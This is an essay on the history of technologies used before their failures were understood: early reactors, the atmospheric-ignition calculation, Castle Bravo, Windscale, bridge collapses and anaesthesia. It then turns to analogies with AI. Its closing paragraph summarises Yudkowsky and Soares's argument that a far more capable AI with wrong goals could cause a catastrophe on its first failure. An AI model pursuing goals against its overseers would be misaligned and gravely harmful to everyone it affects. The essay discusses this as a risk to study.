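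On the night of 1 December, Herbert Anderson's shift finished the 57th layer and stopped. The neutron count showed that the pile would start once somebody pulled out the last cadmium rod. The next day Fermi told a colleague, George Weil, to withdraw that rod a little at a time. Before each step Fermi used a slide rule to work out where the count would level off, and it levelled off about where he expected. In mid-afternoon he predicted that the count would keep climbing after the next step. It did, and he let the pile reach about half a watt before shutting it down.

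Fermi had safeguards as well as calculations. One safety rod would enter the pile automatically if the count rose too high, and it did so once that morning because its trigger was set too low. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding another rod, and three other men waited above the pile with buckets of cadmium solution. Even so, the experiment took place in the middle of a large city. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had planned to build the pile in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. He approved the football field without consulting the university's president. Fermi's measurements gave him good reason to be confident about the chain reaction, but the safety of the people of Chicago also depended on his not having overlooked anything else.

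### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the fusion released enough heat to set off more fusion in the surrounding air, it could spread around the world. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to consult Compton in secret. Nobody could settle the question by trial and error because, as AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* points out, a bad result would have left no survivors to observe it.

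Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found ignition of the atmosphere "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, but they completed it in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. The scientists at the test had relied on earlier calculations.

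The most dangerous reaction they considered was one in which two nitrogen nuclei fuse into magnesium and release a fast helium nucleus. The energy heats the surrounding air, including its electrons, and hot electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy away from the fire. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, the report compared the two rates:

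safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The fire could spread if the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, fell below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three authors deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to touch, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought the fragments could carry. Even then, losses exceeded production at every temperature. The safety factor was in the thousands at the lower temperatures they considered, but fell to about 1.6 at a temperature of around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

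The small margin of 1.6 applies to air far hotter than a bomb could make it. The helium nuclei would travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry their energy out of any smaller fireball. To heat a sphere of air with that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The report estimated that at most 1 per cent would. Only about a kilogram of plutonium fissioned at Trinity, so that bomb fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around a nuclear explosion at only a few million degrees.

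The report still could not rule out a more complicated way for the fire to spread, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that the report gave no probability of disaster and no results from which anyone could calculate one. Yet in an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was "far, far too large". If Compton meant it, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945.

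Bethe was right about nitrogen, but in 1942 he and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They later discovered that this was very difficult. The argument about the atmosphere was more trustworthy because it used values for the unknown numbers that made ignition more likely, rather than best guesses, and the bomb still fell far short of igniting the air.

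Experiments later supported the report's conclusions. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, recalled that nobody directly told his group why the data mattered, for security reasons. In 1979 two physicists at another weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

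### Xenon at Hanford

The first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, was designed to make plutonium at 250 megawatts, 500 million times the power Fermi had allowed in Chicago. DuPont, the chemical company that built it, began construction before a much smaller pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had started up.

The Hanford reactor began its chain reaction late on 26 September 1944, and within a few hours the operators had raised it to about 9 megawatts. When the power started to fall, they kept withdrawing control rods to compensate, but by the following evening the reactor had shut itself down. Some hours later it had recovered enough to restart, but the same thing happened again.

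John Wheeler, a physicist working for DuPont, had already wondered whether some product of fission might absorb enough neutrons to stop a reactor. The timing helped him identify the product as xenon-135 within about two days. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 in just under seven hours. Half of the xenon then decays in about nine hours, unless it absorbs a neutron first. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 4,000 times as readily as uranium-235 does. As xenon built up, it reduced k below 1, and after the shutdown it decayed and k recovered.

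Every 100 fissions produce about 240 neutrons and eventually about 6.5 atoms of xenon-135. If each of those atoms absorbs one neutron, the reactor loses 6.5 / 240, or 2.7 per cent, of its neutrons. In steady running, the share is

neutrons lost = 2.7% × absorption rate / (absorption rate + decay rate)

Here the rates are the chances per hour that a xenon atom will absorb a neutron or decay. At low power there are few neutrons, so nearly all the xenon decays without absorbing one. A rough calculation gives a loss of about 0.1 per cent at 9 megawatts and 1 per cent at 250. That was enough to stop a reactor whose k could barely exceed 1. Nobody had noticed the effect in earlier reactors, which ran at lower power or for shorter periods.

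The physicists' design called for 1,500 fuel channels in a roughly circular pattern. DuPont's engineers, led on this point by George Graves, had insisted on adding channels in the corners of the square graphite block, which brought the total to 2,004. Some of the physicists thought the extra channels were a waste of time. Fueling all 2,004 reduced the share of neutrons that leaked out and raised k enough to overcome the xenon. The reactor reached full power in February 1945.

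Graves had added a third more channels without knowing about xenon, just as a generous factor of safety can protect a rod from fatigue by chance. The amount was partly luck, but DuPont had long experience of chemical plants that behaved differently at full size, and its engineers had good reason to expect surprises. They also had to decide early, because it would not have been safe to drill hundreds of new channels through a radioactive core. Without the extra channels, the reactor would probably have had to run well below its design power, and the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, would have received its plutonium later.

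### Lithium-7 at Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 megatons of TNT. The actual explosion was equivalent to 15 megatons and remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, fuses readily with deuterium and releases a very fast neutron. The remaining lithium was lithium-7, and the designers assumed that it would contribute almost nothing during the explosion. In fact, fast neutrons broke it up:

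lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron

This made extra tritium without using up a neutron. The added fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the ordinary uranium surrounding the fuel. Uranium fission produced about two-thirds of the yield and most of the radioactive fallout.

The designers could have avoided this mistake without a new theory if they had known how often fast neutrons break up lithium-7, which physicists could have measured in a laboratory. LA-602 also lacked a crucial measurement, but it used the most dangerous value that could be justified. Bravo's designers in effect assumed that the lithium-7 breakup rate was close to zero. This was a natural choice for people who worried that the bomb might fail, but it made their yield estimate a poor guide to how far away people needed to be.

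The explosion vaporised coral, and the wind carried radioactive ash eastwards. The ash fell like snow on 64 people living on Rongelap, about 100 miles away, and on 18 others from the same community who were on a neighbouring atoll. The Navy did not evacuate them for about two days. By then many were vomiting, and burns and hair loss followed. American doctors estimated that the people on Rongelap had received about 1,750 mSv. Another 157 islanders on Utirik, further east, received smaller doses. Most of the Rongelap children exposed before the age of ten later developed thyroid growths, and one exposed as a baby died of leukaemia in 1972.

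The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. His doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from a blood transfusion.

The error over lithium-7 explains only part of this harm. The night before the test, forecasters reported that winds at some heights were turning towards Rongelap, but the commanders went ahead. In 1946 the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before tests of bombs less than a five-hundredth as powerful as Bravo. Moving them again would not have required understanding lithium-7, and it could have protected them from the fallout whether the bomb yielded 6 megatons or 15.

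Secrecy made matters worse. No one had warned the islanders what the ash was, and the Americans would not give Japanese doctors a full account of what it contained, which might have revealed how the bomb worked. Within a week of the explosion, American officials had organised a secret study of the islanders' injuries. The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination.

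### Stored energy at Windscale

Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its own bomb. They started up in 1950 and 1951. Fans blew air through each reactor's graphite core and out of a tall chimney. Britain had helped to develop the wartime bomb, but in 1946 the US Congress cut off most nuclear co-operation, so the designers could not draw fully on American experience with irradiated graphite.

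Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in graphite. The displaced atoms store energy and release it as heat when they return. The physicist Eugene Wigner predicted this damage during the war, and engineers call the stored energy *Wigner energy*. In a hot reactor the atoms keep returning to their places, so little energy builds up, but Windscale's graphite was cool enough for it to accumulate.

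The release can sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that warming a gram of graphite by one degree takes 1.2 joules but releases 2 joules of stored energy. The graphite then keeps heating itself until the stored energy runs down or the air carries the heat away. In 1952 the temperature in both reactors rose unexpectedly while they were shut down, and the operators realised that they would have to release the energy on purpose.

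The operators released the energy stored in the graphite by turning off the main fans and running the reactor at low power until the graphite was warm enough to start heating itself. This worked, but some pockets of graphite kept their energy and needed a second heating. Engineers had placed the temperature instruments where the core was hottest in normal running, not where it was hottest during a release. The operators had no detailed manual, and over time managers allowed longer intervals between releases.

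On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth release in the older reactor. The next morning the instruments suggested that parts of the core were cooling too soon, so they heated it again. Two days later they found fuel glowing red in about 150 channels. Workers pushed fuel out of the surrounding channels with steel poles to make a firebreak. They tried carbon dioxide, but it had no effect. On 11 October they poured in water, knowing it might react with the hot metal and cause an explosion. The fire went out after they also shut off the air.

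An official inquiry under William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, blamed the second heating, which it judged had been applied too soon and too quickly, bursting a fuel can. Others have since suspected that the fire began in one of the cartridges of lithium and magnesium being irradiated to make tritium. On either account, the fire resulted from a procedure that the operators had adopted because they knew about Wigner energy. They understood the principle, but not well enough to predict how heat would spread through a core they had already treated eight times, or to know that a second heating was dangerous.

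The chimneys had filters only because John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, insisted on them after construction had begun. They were expensive and awkward to fit, and colleagues called them "Cockcroft's follies". During the fire they caught much of the radioactive dust, though they were far less effective against iodine. Cows ate contaminated grass, so the authorities poured away milk from about 200 square miles of farmland for several weeks. Nobody died at the time. Later estimates of eventual cancer deaths range from about 30 to more than 100, assuming that even small doses carry some risk. The government withheld Penney's full report for thirty years, partly because it wanted to restore nuclear co-operation with the United States.

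### What the theory covered

The theory of the chain reaction prevented the accident that reactor builders feared most, and none of the large wartime reactors ran out of control. Without the theory, engineers could have found the critical size of a pile only by adding uranium until something went wrong, which is how boiler owners had learned how much pressure a boiler could hold.

Knowing the theory did not protect people who ignored the precautions that followed from it. At Los Alamos in August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks by hand around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the ball and raised k. He dropped the last one on top, and died within a month. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflecting shell slightly open above the same ball. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Both men knew what would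 happen if k rose too far. As with the Boeing door plug, preventing these accidents required no further research.

The surprises at Hanford, Bikini and Windscale came from outside the part of the theory that the builders had checked carefully. Xenon at Hanford was a by-product of the reaction, lithium-7 at Bikini was supposed to be a passive part of the fuel, and the graphite at Windscale was there to slow neutrons down. The builders understood the most obvious way nuclear technology could fail before they deployed it, but not several less obvious ones. At Hanford, spare channels limited the consequences to a delay. At Windscale, Cockcroft's filters reduced the harm. At Bikini, the bomb was two and a half times as powerful as expected, the danger zone was too small, and people outside it were harmed.

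The basic theory did help physicists explain the first two surprises quickly. Wheeler recognised xenon within days, whereas engineers took decades to understand why axles broke. After Bravo, the Americans raised their yield estimates for later tests, and within four weeks they exploded a bomb fuelled with natural lithium, which is more than nine-tenths lithium-7. It yielded 11 megatons. But the explanation came too late to help the people of Rongelap, and at Windscale five years of experience with stored energy had not made its release safe.

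## What closed the gap in each case

For all five technologies that were deployed before they were understood, people found ways to reduce the harm before anyone could predict how a new design would fail. The table gives approximate dates for these five and for nuclear technology. The numbers in brackets are years after the first recorded harm, with a minus sign for years before it.

| | Wide use begins | First recorded harm | First effective protective practice | First binding standard | First theory able to predict failure in new designs |
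|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1810s | 1816 | Mechanics' improvements, by 1840 (24) | Act of 1852 (36) | Strength of shells and flues, 1858 (42) |
| Railway axles | 1830s | 1842 | Rounded shoulders, 1843 (1) | German limits on axle loads, after Wöhler's tests | Wöhler's fatigue results, 1870 (28) |
| X-rays | 1896 | 1896 | Short exposures at a distance, 1896 (0) | International dose limit, 1934 (38) | Cancer risk per unit of dose, 1977 (81) |
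| Suspension bridges | 1810s | 1818 | Trusses and stays, 1850s (about 35) | US wind-tunnel rule, after 1940 (more than 122) | Flutter derivatives, 1971 (153) |
| Welded ships | 1941 | 1943 | Rounded corners and riveted straps, 1943 (0) | Rules requiring straps, by 1952 (up to 9) | Fracture mechanics, 1957 (14) |
| Nuclear technology | 1944 | 1945 | Control rods, 1942 (−3) | Plutonium exposure limit, 1944 (−1) | Chain-reaction theory, 1942 (−3) |

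The dates for theory depend most on judgement. Mariotte's seventeenth-century formula for the strength of pipes could not predict when a flue would collapse, so the table uses the year Fairbairn published his experiments on flues. Counting to the 1914 boiler code instead would make the delay 98 years. For X-rays, counting to the conclusive evidence on leukaemia in 1952 shortens the delay from 81 years to 56. For bridges, wind-tunnel tests in 1941, 123 years after the first collapse, could already show whether a particular deck would twist.

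Some of the other entries are generous because they count a gap as closed once a fix was recommended. Rankine recommended rounded shoulders in 1843, but railways did not all adopt them at once. The 1934 X-ray limit was only a recommendation. The 1838 steamboat Act was binding, but it gave inspectors no test to apply, so the table starts with the Act of 1852. The table dates nuclear harm from the first fatal accident at Los Alamos and leaves out the deliberate bombing of Japan.

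A gap can also reopen when engineers use an old material in a new way. Wöhler's results were 84 years old when the Comets broke up in 1954.

### Accidents, standards, theory and experiments

Accidents prompted most of the investigations, but they were a poor guide to what needed fixing. In 1824 the *Aetna*, a steamboat with high-pressure boilers, exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. A bill in the House of Representatives soon called for an inquiry into banning such boilers. Yet Langlois and colleagues report that in the years up to 1832, explosions of lower-pressure boilers injured more people than explosions of high-pressure ones. The count is not adjusted for how much people travelled with each kind, but it gives no support for singling out high pressure. Neither that bill nor another in 1832 passed.

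The public also did not respond in proportion to the danger. In 1860, steamboat explosions on the western rivers killed about 0.04 people per million person-miles. American car accidents killed 0.034 people per million vehicle-miles in 1977. The two measures are not quite comparable, and the steamboat figure leaves out fires and sinkings, but explosions were not obviously more dangerous than the car accidents a later public accepted. Congress responded to individual disasters rather than to the rate of explosions, which was falling.

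The case for standards rests mainly on that law. Langlois and colleagues' model implies that, allowing for other trends, deaths from explosions relative to travel were about 83 per cent lower from 1853 onwards. The timing is less certain, because they still found a drop of nearly half when they reran their analysis of explosions as if the law had taken effect in 1854 or 1856. The law may have worked gradually, or better pumps and gauges may have been spreading anyway.

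Standards mostly spread practices that somebody had already found useful. Western boat owners themselves wanted the government to take over the cost of inspections and pushed it to license engineers. But a standard can spread a mistake just as widely. The Comet's cabin exceeded the official strength requirement, and Moisseiff's bridge met the accepted standards of its day.

Theory came too late to explain most of the fall in deaths. Explosions on the western rivers had already dropped by about 98 per cent relative to travel between 1825 and 1858, when Fairbairn published his work on flues. Better analysis sometimes encouraged designers to take more risk, as deflection theory did. Henry Petroski's *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* (1995) points out that some of the worst bridge failures in history happened between the 1840s and the 1930s, even as methods of analysis kept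 improving.

Controlled experiment comes closest to being the common element. Investigators burst boilers in a quarry, spun iron bars until they broke, X-rayed rats, mounted bridge decks on springs and struck notched steel with a pendulum. Fermi measured neutrons in stacks of graphite before he built a reactor. The main exception is cancer from radiation, for which the decisive evidence came from records of doctors' deaths and from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People also drew wrong conclusions from experiments that left out a condition that mattered, as when de Havilland tested a cabin that had already been overloaded. The Franklin Institute's findings on boilers did little to improve safety on the rivers while hardly anyone there had read them.

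### Reducing harm and designing something new

Protective practices made existing designs safer, and theory later allowed engineers to depart from those designs without having to learn from accidents whether they had gone too far. Much of the disagreement over what ended these accidents comes from treating the two achievements as one.

Shipyards could stop a crack in a welded ship with a riveted strap, but they couldn't calculate how long a crack a larger ship could survive, or how tough its steel needed to be, until they had Irwin's stress intensity. Roebling's trusses and stays kept bridges standing, but nobody could tell how much stiffening a longer bridge needed, or how much a designer could safely remove. X-ray operators could reduce their exposure by standing further from the tube without knowing the risk of cancer, but a regulator setting a limit for a new kind of work needed an estimate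 of risk per unit of dose.

Proven designs and generous margins can therefore keep an industry fairly safe without a theory. But both cost money, and competition and ambition push designers to abandon proven designs and cut margins, which is dangerous when they don't yet have the theory.

### Experiments that could have come first

Most of the decisive experiments needed only equipment that already existed when the technology came into use. The Franklin Institute's bursting tests used small boilers, a fire and some instruments, and somebody could have run them before the *Washington* exploded in 1816. Wöhler's first fatigue machine needed little more than a turning shaft and a spring, which a good workshop could have supplied in the 1830s. Metallurgists had been breaking notched bars for about forty years when the Liberty programme began, and testing cold hull plate the same way would probably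 have shown how brittle it could become.

X-rays are a mixed case. Experimenters could have exposed rats in early 1896 and might have settled the argument about burns within months, but it lasted until 1900. An experiment on cancer would have taken much longer, and nobody yet had a reason to start one. For suspension bridges, the answer depends on the date, because builders in the 1820s had no wind tunnels and the designers of the Tacoma bridge did.

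People usually lacked a reason to choose the right test, a difficulty that Downer finds in all testing. A shipbuilder in 1941 could have tested steel plate for corrosion, repeated loading, weak welds and many other things, and had no obvious reason to start with the effects of cold and notches until ships broke.

Testers can rely less on guessing how a technology will fail if they reproduce the conditions of service as fully as possible and continue until something breaks. The engineers who tested a complete Comet in a water tank did not have to know where it would crack, and de Havilland could have run such a test before the first passenger flight. However, testers cannot easily speed up a harm that takes thirty years to appear.

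### Bridge failures thirty years apart

In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, who had supervised Sibly's doctoral thesis on structural failures, published a study of 143 accidents. According to Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle*, they identified a series of sudden failures in well-established types of bridge, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, each 28 to 33 years after the last.

The 1847 failure was on a railway bridge over the River Dee, near the border of England and Wales. Robert Stephenson had built it with cast-iron girders nearly 100 feet long and added wrought-iron ties to strengthen them. Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that the government inspector disliked this type of bridge but passed it because so many others seemed to be working. In May 1847, workers spread five inches of stone on the deck, partly to protect the timber from locomotive sparks. The bridge collapsed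 under the next train, and five people died. UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* puts the factor of safety at only 1.5. The ties probably squeezed the girders lengthwise and made them buckle sideways.

In December 1879 a gale blew the highest spans of the Tay Bridge in Scotland into the river, along with a train carrying 75 passengers. The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force the bridge may have faced that night. A recent study of photographs of the wreckage suggests that passing trains had also caused fatigue cracks in some of the bridge's iron fastenings.

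Bouch had also been planning a bridge over the Firth of Forth, but he lost the commission. His successors built a cantilever bridge, in which huge arms reach out from each pier towards the middle of the span. Its success led engineers around the world to copy it. The Quebec Bridge in Canada was designed to have a span almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's, but in 1907 some of its compressed steel members buckled during construction, and 75 of the 86 workers present died. Engineers then turned to suspension bridges for the longest spans, and the next failure in the series was at Tacoma.

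The last case involved a newer type of bridge, whose deck rests on hollow steel boxes. In 1970 two of these bridges collapsed during construction. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed 4 people and that of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35, according to Firth in *Learning from history*. The boxes' thin plates buckled because they were slightly out of shape and welding had left stress in them.

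Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had followed accepted methods and failed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones. In an invented example, a steel strut crushes under a load of 100 tonnes and buckles under 300. A designer who checks only for crushing lets it carry 50 tonnes, for a safety factor of 2. A later bridge uses a strut that is just as thick but twice as long. It still crushes at 100 tonnes, but the buckling load of a slender strut falls with the square of its length, so it now buckles at 75. The true safety factor is 1.5, although the designer's calculation still gives 2. At three times the original length, the strut buckles at about 33 tonnes, so it fails under its ordinary load of 50 tonnes and the bridge falls.

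Petroski argues that nobody notices in time because success makes engineers less careful. In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), he describes a cycle. After a disaster, engineers try a new form and work carefully from first principles. As it succeeds, they build longer and more slender bridges and forget why the first designers were careful. Thirty years is about one professional generation, and Sibly and Walker suggested that knowledge might get lost between one generation and the next. In a 2006 article published by the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), Petroski doubts that better theories or computer models will end such failures, because the people using them will still be prone to complacency.

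The thirty-year interval is weak evidence. If three dates fell at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that all four intervals would be at least 28 years is about one in 1,400. But that calculation applies only if someone fixed the list of failures before looking at the dates. With 20 serious failures to choose from, there are 1,140 possible sets of three, and chance alone would produce about one set as evenly spaced as this. Many other bridges fell in those years, including one at Dixon, Illinois, whose collapse in 1873 killed 46 people, nine times as many as died at the Dee. Sibly and Walker had reasons other than timing for their choices, and they offered the interval only as "a point for discussion".

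Later events have not made the pattern more convincing. In 1993 Petroski predicted that the type of bridge most likely to fail around 2000 was the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs directly from its towers on straight cables. Engineers first intended this type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000. Many of the cables shook in wind and rain, but engineers fitted dampers and no such disaster followed. Petroski then counted two footbridges that had swayed under crowds, the Millennium Bridge in London and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, though neither had collapsed. After a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range". He later left that collapse out because its cause was undersized steel plates rather than a new type of behaviour, but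 this flexibility about what counts makes his prediction hard to prove wrong.

The idea that success erodes caution does not depend on the interval, and the Dee inspector's reasoning is a good example of it. But the idea explains past failures better than it predicts future ones, because spans and engineers' confidence grew in the same way with cable-stayed bridges, without a comparable collapse. It also explains only a small share of bridge failures. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) examined more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000 and attributed over half to floods and the erosion they cause, and another fifth to overloading and collisions.

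### Anaesthesia and the bias in the cases

The five main cases, like those on Sibly and Walker's list, were chosen because they involved accidents, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a technology without a theory does serious harm. The record of accidents is also incomplete. In 1973 a box-girder bridge in East Germany fell, killing four people, and the authorities kept the collapse secret, according to Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse*. Some dangerous designs never fail. Petroski told *Discover* that if the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg, people would have praised the design and built even bigger liners.

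General anaesthesia became much safer while researchers were still arguing about how it works. They agree that anaesthetics act on proteins in nerve cells, but not on whether each drug works mainly through one of them. Doctors often describe propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, as acting on the receptor for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. In *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026) reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that propofol reaches half its maximum effect on that receptor at 5.4 micromoles per litre, but needs only 3.1 for one type of nicotinic receptor and 4.2 for a channel called HCN1. Most other anaesthetics also affected several targets at similar concentrations. Kale and colleagues take this as support for the view that anaesthesia comes from many effects at once.

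Hannah Greener, one of the first people known to have died under anaesthesia, was treated by a doctor who knew little about the drug or how to revive her. A century later, anaesthesia in hospitals still killed about one patient in 2,000, according to the American foundation for anaesthesia safety (APSF, 1999).

The largest study of what happened next, *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012), combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million operations under general anaesthesia. Deaths due solely to the anaesthetic fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s. Deaths from any cause around the time of surgery fell from about 10,600 per million to 1,200, even though patients were on average sicker in the later studies.

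More than nine-tenths of the fall in deaths from anaesthesia alone came between the first two periods, so it is hard to credit the best-known standards with most of it. Harvard's teaching hospitals and the American Society of Anesthesiologists both published these standards in 1986, requiring staff to monitor every patient's breathing, circulation and oxygen throughout the operation. They came after malpractice insurance had become expensive and a 1982 television documentary had alarmed the public. Almost every American anaesthetist adopted the national standards, though Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, call the evidence behind them "speculative".

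Later evidence did not settle whether the Harvard hospitals' monitoring rules prevented accidents. A review of more than a million operations there between 1976 and 1988 found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia. Better monitoring might have prevented eight of them, and only one of those eight happened after the hospitals introduced the rules in mid-1985. But if the eight had been spread evenly over the years, only about two would have happened that late, so the difference could easily be chance.

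A randomised trial of 20,802 patients tested the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. Staff using it noticed more episodes of low oxygen, but the trial found no difference in deaths or complications. It was far too small to detect a difference in deaths from anaesthesia, because at a rate of 52 per million, a group that size would have about one such death.

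The figures are also limited because Bainbridge and colleagues used raw death rates, and doctors disagree about which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. The decline appeared only in richer countries. In poorer ones, deaths to which anaesthesia contributed became more common, though few early studies exist. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed studies from 1966 to 2000 and argued that death rates had been roughly stable in recent decades and that there was not enough evidence of a decline. Most of the improvement in Bainbridge's results came before the 1990s, and much of it may have come before the period Lagasse reviewed, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Better training, safer drugs, closer monitoring and better care after surgery all probably helped, but the studies aren't detailed enough to separate their effects.

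Doctors made anaesthesia much safer without knowing how it works, but they did understand the main way it kills. All eight preventable accidents at the Harvard hospitals happened because the patient did not get enough air or oxygen, and doctors could know this was fatal without a theory of unconsciousness. Anaesthetists could also see most problems within minutes and respond, and they repeated similar procedures thousands of times. By contrast, X-ray operators had to wait decades to see the worst harm, and bridge designers kept building longer spans than anyone had tried before.

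## How far AI resembles the earlier technologies

Computer scientists have compared their field with these older technologies since at least 1992. Some cite exploding boilers as a reason for restraint, while others cite the steam engine as proof that an invention can be useful before there is a theory to explain it.

### Steam engines and software

Nancy Leveson, then at the University of Washington, compared software to high-pressure steam engines when engineers were starting to let computers control dangerous machinery. Computers had caused few serious accidents by then. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994), first presented in 1992, she credited this to restraint in using them where lives were at stake, and expected that restraint to weaken.

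Leveson's history of steam engines, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), centers on James Watt, who refused to build high-pressure engines because he thought they would explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built them. His campaign against them slowed their spread in England. Makers added safety valves, and lead plugs that would melt if a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson thinks this was because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and had misjudged the people who would run it. She thought software was in a similar position, because hardware was improving faster than anyone's ability to write safe programs for it.

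She was right that the number of explosions rose, but Langlois and colleagues later estimated that the rate of explosions relative to travel on the western rivers fell tenfold between 1825 and 1852. Her history is good evidence that a safety device can fail when its designers misunderstand the danger, as Evans's "safety guard" did, but weaker evidence that a technology stays dangerous until scientists understand it.

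### Alchemy and thermodynamics

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, but he did not want health care and public debate to depend on methods nobody understood.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared attacking the field for lacking a theory to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". Theorists, he argued, prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He also thought insisting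 on theory had already done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although it often did.

LeCun is right that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, and Vincenti also found few cases in which theory came first. But LeCun's examples are about how inventions work, while Rahimi was worried about whether people could rely on them. The telescope came before optics, but nobody died as a result. Even once engineers had thermodynamics, they could not use it to predict when a riveted seam would tear. Watt is also an awkward example for LeCun, because he recognized the danger of high-pressure boilers without Carnot's theory.

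Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, asks why people call AI alchemy but don't say the same of medicine, which also lacks much of its theory. He answers that biologists can usually tell whether to look for an explanation in molecules or in cells, while AI researchers often can't tell whether a neural network's behaviour comes from individual units, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. Developers therefore use testing as a substitute for understanding, whereas aircraft makers, he suggests, test machines whose limits they already understand. De Havilland, however, relied on tests of the Comet's cabin because it did not trust its methods of calculating the stress around a window.

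### Falling bridges, a single fatal failure, or an ordinary technology

In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, the statistician Michael Jordan compared building large systems that make decisions from data to putting up buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed. Some of those structures fell down in ways nobody had foreseen.

Jordan's example came from his own family. An ultrasound scan of his unborn child showed white spots near the heart, and a geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the link between spots and risk came from a British study that had used a scanner with lower resolution. He suspected that the spots on the newer machine were visual noise. The couple declined a follow-up test that carried a risk to the baby, and the child was healthy. Something similar happened with the bridges in Sibly and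 Walker's list, where a rule that had worked in one range of conditions failed outside it. Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering to deal with such problems. That would probably help, though bridge engineering was already a mature profession in the 1930s and its engineers had forgotten what earlier ones knew.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and cannot read a system's goals from its internal numbers. People normally learn to control a technology by watching it fail. But if an AI system became far more capable than humans and had the wrong goals, the first serious failure could kill everyone, so safety methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the 1986 explosion at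 Chernobyl, which happened even though physicists understood reactors far better than anyone understands AI.

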